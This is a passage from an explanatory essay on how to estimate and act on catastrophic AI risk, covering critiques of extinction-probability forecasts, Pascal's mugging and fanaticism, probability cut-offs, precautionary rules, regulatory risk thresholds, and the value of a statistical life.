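The most thorough critique of these estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They have no objection to forecasting as research, but they worry that governments may impose burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, based on numbers nobody can justify to the people who bear the burden. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a theory or a personal track record, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

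Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar events to count. Car insurers can count accidents among millions of drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build AI far more capable than people or keep control of it. Counting deaths from AI so far would not help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that there are too few for a good trendline and that they come from current technology, while the worry is about future systems.

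A theory can let people estimate the risk of events nobody has observed, as astronomers do for large asteroid impacts. They have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. We have no comparable theory of how technology and governance will develop.

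The remaining basis for estimates is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue nobody can score for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The better forecaster would have a 95% chance of scoring better only after around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or around a trillion under another.

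Those figures are so large mostly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs a tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. If someone correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. Scoring can therefore expose inflated small probabilities wherever many similar events exist. No similar events exist for extinction from AI, so the scoring problem is the reference-class problem again.

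Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but leave these aside because, they say, the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but estimating the size of a risk requires considering errors in both directions.

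Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The best short reply is a reader's comment under their essay, which points out that the risk could also be high and asks why governments shouldn't check that their policies would do good in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but nobody can measure the accuracy of that probability judgement either. A government that does nothing still has to explain its choice to the public if things go wrong.

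In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends publishing probabilities because they let people track who has been right about AI progress and can complement scenario planning. Tracking works well for predictions that can be checked within a few years, but it does not establish whether estimates of extinction risk can be trusted. Todd's results suggest that a good record in one subject may not carry over to another.

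Forecasters rarely state which safety measures they assume when they estimate the risk of extinction, a problem raised in another comment. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact as if nobody would try to deflect it, but AI risk has no equivalent baseline, because companies work on making their products controllable anyway. A respondent who says 2% may be counting on a great deal of future safety work, so it would be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason to skip the work. The Delphi study partly addresses this problem by giving separate estimates with and without extra measures.

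### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than one number. For example, a die might have a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which Lohn calls its Belief, and could be as high as four in six if all the unseen faces have stars, which is its Plausibility. Someone who must give a single probability might say one in three, based on the three visible faces, but that would hide how much is unknown.

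Lohn proposes expressing an estimate of catastrophic AI risk as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a confident view that catastrophe is unlikely. The same 25% could come from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which means the expert has almost no evidence either way. One study that Lohn cites found a 250-fold gap between a "concerned" group at 25% and "sceptics" at 0.1%. Asking people to state their ignorance separately might show that some of this gap comes from how they turn a lack of evidence into a number.

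The extra numbers help locate disagreements but do not determine how much to spend. In the example with high ignorance, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, so anyone calculating expected harm would still have to choose a probability between the two.

### Correcting for flawed arguments

A very low estimate has a particular weakness, because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how to allow for this, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their main case. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The argument gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

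P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it were wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the argument's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Improving the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the total, but asking independent experts to look for mistakes could lower it, if their review reduced the chance of an undetected mistake.

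The weak point in this calculation is the 1% figure for the risk if the argument is flawed. If that risk were one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more general objection that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The correction therefore cannot turn a bad estimate into a good one, but it does show that an extremely small figure needs support from outside the argument that produced it.

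The correction changes extreme estimates of AI risk the most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. An estimate of 20% then falls only to 18.1%, but an estimate of 0.01% rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. An estimate of 99.9% falls to 90%, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. Near-certainty in either direction is therefore justified only if the argument for it is very unlikely to contain a mistake.

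### Why the mean matters more than the median

Someone who is honestly unsure of the risk may have several values in mind. Suppose a minister gives half the weight to a risk of 0.1% and half to a risk of 20%. The minister's overall probability is the weighted average:

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1005, or about 10%

Expected harm is calculated the same way. If a catastrophe would kill L people, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 0.001 × L plus 0.5 × 0.2 × L, which equals L times the mean probability. If it would kill all 8.2 billion people, that is about 824 million expected deaths, nearly all of them from the 20% case.

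The median can be badly misleading here. If the weights were 60% on 0.1% and 40% on 20%, the median would be 0.1% and the mean about 8%. Using the median would give 8.2 million expected deaths instead of about 660 million. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that common scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of a wide range of beliefs, although the median may be closer to what people intuitively think of as their true belief. For calculating expected harm, the mean is the right figure to report.

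The distinction explains much of the surprising gap between the estimates in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a charitable fund's contest. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about six steps towards catastrophe. The steps include strong incentives to build highly capable AI, safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones, and AI growing powerful enough to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, and when Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%. Yet the essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, with a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%.

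Bates reached 1.6% by treating each step as uncertain and combining the possible values into a distribution of risks. A low value at any one step makes the product low, so most of the results are indeed small. But when the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the average risk across all the results is still about 18.7%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, and very low values affect it much more than they affect the simple mean. For the minister with half the weight on 0.1% and half on 20%, this method also gives 1.6%, and using that figure to calculate expected deaths would give less than a sixth of the right answer. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for the simple mean.

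Multiplying guessed probabilities can also mislead when the uncertainties are linked, as Davila Montenegro (2026) warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal weight on both. If the steps are independent, the mean risk is 25%. If their probabilities are always high together or low together, it is half of 1% plus half of 81%, or 41%. If safe AI is hard to build, powerful AI could easily be hard to contain too, so a calculation that ignores such links probably understates the mean risk.

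The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the numbers come from different people. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 2%. The mean is right for someone who thinks all ten are equally likely to be correct, but too high for someone who suspects that the tenth person misread the question. Choosing between the 5% median and the 16.2% mean of the 2023 survey involves the same judgement about how far to trust the highest answers.

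Bates's practical advice applies whichever average one prefers. If the risk is either very low or very high, research that shows which could be more useful than another attempt to refine the average.

### From scenarios to losses

Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three co-authors start further back, with the problem that nobody has imagined all the ways AI could cause a disaster. In *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), they sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on past losses covers only the catastrophes that have happened. Their method tries to move events out of the unimagined category and then put numbers on them:

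1. One team writes detailed scenarios, including what causes the disaster and what might limit it.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into a distribution of losses, and the teams repeat the process.

In a simple loss model from insurance, catastrophes arrive at random at some average yearly rate, and each causes a loss drawn from a probability distribution. The expected yearly loss is the rate times the average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that familiar kinds of AI incidents happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, or $100 million a year. An unprecedented scenario with a 1-in-500 chance each year and a loss of $200 billion would add $400 million to the expected yearly loss. An estimate based only on past losses would then include a fifth of the total.

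Carpenter and colleagues argue that the method can also calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters have to judge a specific chain of events instead of a vague dread. Each added detail can only make a story less likely, but people often find a vivid, detailed story more convincing than a bare outline. That tendency is a good reason to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, as the paper recommends.

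Carpenter (2026) has since proposed putting the idea into practice in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter argues that it should require the same for the most severe AI risks. *Dark Speculation* quotes one of the government's terrorism scenarios, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Given the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs.

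The quoted passage is not about how likely the bomb is, so the precedent supports using insurers to estimate severity much more than likelihood. Insurers can build up a severity estimate from the buildings and workers they cover. For a cyberattack on hospitals or banks, such an estimate would improve on a survey's broad bands. Underwriters' probabilities for AI disasters without precedent would face the same objection as everyone else's, though the written scenarios would at least make clear what each number refers to. Insurance losses are also a poor measure of extinction, because no one would be left to make a claim.

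## Tiny probabilities, precaution and fixed limits on risk

Calculating expected harm requires probabilities, and the available estimates for AI catastrophe are poor. Even with better estimates, if there is no limit to how large a harm can be, a large enough harm would dominate the calculation however small its probability. Philosophers and regulators have proposed several other rules: ignoring very small probabilities, planning for the worst case, or setting a limit on risk in advance and staying below it.

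### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies the sacrifices of living as a believer. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, described a version without infinities. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. Even with three arrows instead of four, the number is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below.

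One common formal approach assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses whose shortest descriptions are longer. If a threat gives the number of deaths in Knuth's up-arrow notation, adding an arrow barely lengthens the description, so it barely lowers the probability, but it enormously increases the number of deaths. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override every other consideration.

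*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

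One reply to the mugger is that bigger promises are less believable. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way about money, giving a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the wallet's contents and a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. That assumption is sensible for ordinary cheats, but the reply needs it to hold for every possible promise, and the short description of 3↑↑↑↑3 is a reason to doubt that it does. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested another reply, that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. The two possibilities would have to cancel exactly, though, because with so many lives at stake the slightest imbalance would decide the matter.

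### Fanaticism and its alternatives

The mugging depends on the same fanaticism as Nordhaus's asteroid example. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any modest good and any tiny probability, there is some much larger good such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value without a limit on value must accept this claim. For example, they must prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than a trillion lives to saving one life for certain.

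Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the view for harms: for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse than the certainty of that outcome. A government that accepted this would let a million people die for certain to remove a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe.

Most people find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, citing an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The more interesting defence is that rejecting fanaticism also has absurd results.

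Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², the next 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. After 693 trades the ticket will probably fail. After 50,000, it promises 10 to the power of 50,000 years and has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working. There are three ways to respond:

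- Take every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse some trade, even though the devil could raise the prize without limit in return for a tiny drop in probability. They call this timidity.
- Accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

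Timidity can have implausible consequences, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing the prize so that 99 in every 100 wins save 10,000 people and the other one saves 999 is clearly an improvement. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle. That would mean at least one of the changes was not an improvement, although each made the usual prize ten times larger and, in a rare case, reduced the number saved by at most one.

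Timidity also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If there is an upper limit on how good the world can be, the value of relieving poverty today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on what happened long ago in distant galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar point about ancient Egypt, whose history should not affect a decision about a vaccination programme today.

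Wilkinson adds that those who reject fanaticism must accept one of two strange results. The first is that their choice between two gambles can change when every prize is multiplied by the same amount. The second is that there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than the most trivial prize at the higher one.

Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however remote, to any certain finite one. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot all be satisfied in full generality. That seems right, but it is far from showing that anyone should pay the mugger. The arguments show that every simple rule gives a bad answer in some cases, and people can reasonably disagree about which bad answer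 to accept.

The dispute over fanaticism matters less for catastrophes if only people now alive count. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of killing everyone then amounts to less than a millionth of an expected death. Fanaticism becomes a practical problem when people count future lives without limit.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The oldest way to avoid the mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people that age ignore that risk. Condorcet proposed a cut-off of 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds.

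Monton argues that because people live only once, someone who keeps betting on long shots will very probably have a worse life than someone who does not, whatever the average over many imaginary lives. Wilkinson grants that this has force for choices about one's own life but thinks it is weaker in ethics, where so many people make decisions that the long shots eventually succeed. (Extinction is an exception, as it was for Zhao's long-run argument.) Smith argues instead that no real person can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a reasonable rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the margin would need its own margin. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, they may also ignore those below two in a million, and repeating this step would eventually let them ignore every probability.

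The most damaging objection to ignoring risks below a cut-off is that a large risk can be divided into parts that each fall below it. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 10% over the next century, spread evenly. The risk on any particular day is then about 1 in 365,000, which is below both Buffon's cut-off and Condorcet's. Someone who considers each day separately can therefore ignore a risk that they would have to act on if they considered the whole century. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, makes this point against people who dismiss extinction risks as too small to matter. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that anyone using a cut-off becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below it.

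Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix for the first problem called "tail discounting". One adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one and disregards them only if the total is below the cut-off, so it makes no difference how one divides time into periods. Pruss (2022) proposes reducing extreme values to a less extreme level instead of ignoring them, which also avoids dismissing every result of a lottery in which each result is improbable.

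A harder problem arises when the response to a risk is divided among many people. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, and a billion people could each launch a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. Together they would have a 63% chance of success. If they all ignored probabilities below 1 in 100 million, each would see no point in launching, and everyone would die. Kosonen suggests that people should consider the chance that the whole group succeeds. A commenter on a summary of the paper objected that nobody controls what the rest of the group does, so it is unclear why a person who cares only about results should consider the group's chance. The objection has some force when individuals decide separately, but it doesn't apply to a government that could order all the launches itself.

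*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, seems to offer the most defensible version of the idea. It distinguishes small probabilities that come from a well-understood process, such as the missile's one in a billion, from small numbers that merely express doubt, such as the chance that the mugger has magic powers. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the mugger's chance is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion. People may round that number down because it has no real basis, but they should keep the missile's. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues on different grounds for a similar view, that rational people may ignore outlandish possibilities.

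### Whether concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes dismiss work on AI catastrophe as a Pascal's mugging, and a common reply is that the probability of catastrophe is too high for that. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that this reply misses the point. What matters is the probability that an action averts the catastrophe:

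probability averted = P(catastrophe without the action) − P(catastrophe with it)

If the risk is 10% and a donation lowers it to 9.9999999%, the donor has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference. The donor cannot work out that chance from the 10% alone. A low risk would not prove the critics right either, because an action that removed most of a 0.1% risk would have more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of making the difference, which is far too high to count as a tiny probability.

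Kosonen's rough calculation assumes a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI over the next century, and that spending $1 billion on safety would remove a hundredth of that risk, an absolute reduction of 1 in 100,000. A $10,000 donation would then reduce the risk by 1 in 10 billion, saving an expected 0.82 of the people now alive. The same sum spent on malaria nets would save about 2.5 lives, so the nets are better unless future generations count. But if the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the billion dollars still removes a hundredth of it, the donation saves an expected 41 lives.

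The case for spending on AI safety can therefore be judged without astronomical numbers, whereas the mugger's argument depends on them. The weak point in the case for spending is the assumption that a billion dollars removes a hundredth of the risk. If the true figure were a hundred-thousandth, the 41 lives would fall to about 0.04. There is no good evidence for either figure, and by Rethink Priorities' test this lack of evidence is a more serious worry than the small size of the result.

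Small individual chances are also normal in public life. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates the chance of casting the deciding vote as between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters. With 10 million voters, that is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. Few people consider voting for the sake of the country a Pascal's mugging. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* notes that a probability cut-off could also have the odd result that one person has reason to refuse a project that a group of 100 has reason to join.

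Some arguments about the future do deserve to be called Pascal's muggings. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint, arguing that everyday acts have some infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. No one can say how the pint would help, or why it would help more than it harmed. By contrast, a safety test that catches a dangerous model before release has a mechanism people can examine. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* goes further than this comparison supports. It argues that once a possible infinite loss passes a threshold of plausibility, it outweighs every finite gain. On that reasoning, neither the size of the probability nor how much a precaution reduces it matters beyond the threshold.

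### Precaution and the worst case

Precautionary rules address the opposite worry, that people will use uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a mild version, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This permits action but doesn't specify how much. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might cause serious harm, or require the activity's supporters to show that it is safe.

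The sharpest formal version of precaution is maximin, under which a decision-maker compares the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule uses no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts them, but it is unworkable as a general rule. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a New Yorker who followed it would have to turn down a much better job in Chicago and keep a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

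John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it reasonable only when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) and added that the threats considered must be realistic, which is meant to exclude cases like the mugger and the plane crash.

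AI meets the first of Rawls's conditions fairly well, and extinction certainly meets the last. The condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is harder to meet, because advanced AI might cure common cancers, and someone with cancer would care a lot about that. A person who expects AI to bring mainly convenience and profit can accept maximin much more easily than one who expects it to save millions of lives. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic also reintroduces a rough judgement of probability, since a realistic threat is presumably one that is not too unlikely.

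The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution, arguing in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but leaves others to die waiting for good ones. Precaution seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook the rest. Releasing a powerful AI model might let terrorists build a virus, but withholding it might leave the world without a vaccine for a natural one.

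Sunstein still supported a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. He proposed that when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, governments should take precautions against it, while considering the costs and dangers of those precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel offered another reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), arguing that the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must also apply to the harm it might do. If there is a credible way a model could lead to a pandemic, but only a vague hope that it would prevent one, the principle does not forbid both the model and the precautions against it.

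Steel's reply works when the evidence is much stronger on one side. When there are credible catastrophes on both sides, people have to compare their likelihoods, so they are again using something like expected harm.

### Limits set in advance

By contrast, engineers and safety regulators often choose a risk threshold, a limit on likelihood and severity, before they assess a particular project. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, British practice is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

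A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people would die together. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would only just reach the British limit for an individual, even though it amounts to about 1% a century. Regulators therefore also use frequency-against-fatalities (F–N) curves. These are exceedance curves that show the yearly frequency, rather than the probability, of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a plant's curve must stay below it.

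The slope of the line reflects how much rarer regulators think larger accidents should be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the deaths, the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million a year. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is steeper. It allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 deaths once in 10 million years, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Extended to a million deaths, the Dutch guideline gives a limit of 1 in a quadrillion a year.

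Neither limit was designed for catastrophes on this scale, and no one could show that an AI system met the Dutch figure. But comparing AI risk with these limits shows how far AI is from ordinary industrial standards. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of catastrophe above 10% over five years for most of their risks, or about 2% a year. If only one in a thousand of those catastrophes killed a million people, the risk would still be 2,000 times the extended British limit.

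Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider how to use such limits for the most capable general-purpose models. A threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. But risk estimates are unreliable, and companies would have a reason to produce low ones.

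Koessler and colleagues propose using the limit indirectly. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, the level of risk it will accept, by weighing the harm against the benefits and the cost of safeguards. It then works out how a model could lead to the harm, and at what level of ability the estimated risk would cross that threshold. That level of ability becomes a "capability threshold", such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. The company relies on the capability threshold in daily decisions because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how many deaths it will cause. They want risk thresholds to inform these decisions but not determine them, and think regulators have the best claim to set the risk thresholds.

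In 2025 the main published rules used capability thresholds but did not set the limit on risk that is supposed to justify them. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define tiers of risk by what a model can do. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. The companies also agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they can use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

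The companies' frameworks from that year were similar. OpenAI had "High" and "Critical" capability levels, Google DeepMind had "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic tied its safeguards to abilities such as helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. None of the three stated a maximum probability of catastrophe. xAI's framework did contain numbers, including a limit of 1 in 20 on how often a model could answer forbidden questions, but these described behaviour in tests. The documents showed which abilities would trigger more protection, but not whether each company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of disaster or only 1 in a million.

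Thresholds can have the same splitting problem as cut-offs. If 20 models each stay just within a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk is about 0.2% a year, or 2% a decade, so it is necessary to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each model.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that would save 200 lives a year for the next 20 years through better medical diagnosis. It could also help someone cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people. More work on safeguards would make such a pandemic less likely. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities cover the whole time the model is in use.

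| Option | Chance of pandemic | Expected deaths from pandemic | Lives lost by waiting | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Release after one year | 1 in 200,000 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Release after three years | 1 in 2 million | 5 | 600 | 605 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

To minimise expected harm, the developer should wait one year. Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 excludes the pandemic from the calculation, so the developer should release now. A fixed limit of one in a million on the probability of an accident that kills more than a million people allows only the last two options, and waiting three years leads to fewer deaths. Under maximin, the developer should never release, since a worst case of 4,000 deaths is better than one of 10 million. Rawls and Gardiner would not use maximin here, because the table includes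 probabilities, but they might if the developer had no confidence in those probabilities.

If every probability in the table is ten times too low, most of the answers change. Minimising expected harm now means waiting three years, with 650 expected deaths compared with 700 for waiting one year. The risk of immediate release is no longer small enough for the cut-off to exclude it, so under that rule the developer should wait one year. None of the releases meets the fixed limit. Maximin gives the same answer as before.

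If the probabilities stay at their original values but the pandemic would kill all 8.2 billion people, waiting three years has an expected toll of 4,700 deaths, so never releasing becomes the best option on expected harm too. Immediate release is still best under the cut-off, and the fixed limit still allows release after three years unless the regulator has set a stricter limit for extinction.

Adding a single scenario, however improbable, can reverse maximin's recommendation. Suppose someone points out that a natural pandemic might begin next month and kill 20 million people, and that the model would certainly stop it. The worst case is now 10 million deaths if the developer releases the model immediately and at least 20 million under every other option. Maximin therefore recommends releasing the model today, whereas before it recommended never releasing it.

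## How much prevention is worth

The developer in the worked example weighed lives against lives. Most decisions about prevention weigh money against lives or property, and the classic rule for them comes from a dispute over a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for not taking them if

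B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during daylight working hours.

Read literally, the rule compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected harm, as if the precaution removed all of it. Few precautions do. Economists therefore usually restate the rule for the change that the precaution makes:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where p₀ is the probability without the precaution and p₁ the probability with it. Suppose a barge and its cargo are worth $1 million and have a 10% chance of sinking this year. A daytime attendant costs $30,000 and lowers the chance to 4%, which is worth $60,000. Adding a night attendant costs another $30,000 and lowers it only from 4% to 3%, which is worth $10,000. The two attendants together cost $60,000 and save $70,000, so the package passes, but the owner does better by hiring only the first. Each additional precaution has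 to pay for itself.

For AI, the burden B includes both the cost of safety research and the benefits lost when a precaution delays a useful product.

### The value of a statistical life

To apply the rule to deaths, we need a monetary value for L. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

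Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes the two usual ways of estimating the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs and how much drivers spend on airbags. American agencies mostly use the wage studies. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

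The $10 million value of a life is reliable only for small risks. It equals about 180 years of consumption for an average American, so removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth 1.8% of a year's consumption, which people can afford. By the same calculation, removing a 1% risk would be worth 180% of a year's consumption, which nobody can pay out of a single year. Giving up each further dollar also hurts more as a person gets poorer. On a standard utility curve, in which halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, someone would give up about 64% of a year's consumption to remove the 1% risk. One person could borrow to pay more, but a whole society mostly can't.

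Wage studies also don't measure how much more people would pay to protect their families and their country at the same time. A roofer who accepts a higher wage for a dangerous job expects their children to survive and perhaps to inherit the money. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the usual figure is also too low for catastrophes because of how people would die. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents, because cancer tends to be more unpleasant, and the same could be said of starving after a nuclear war.

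### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

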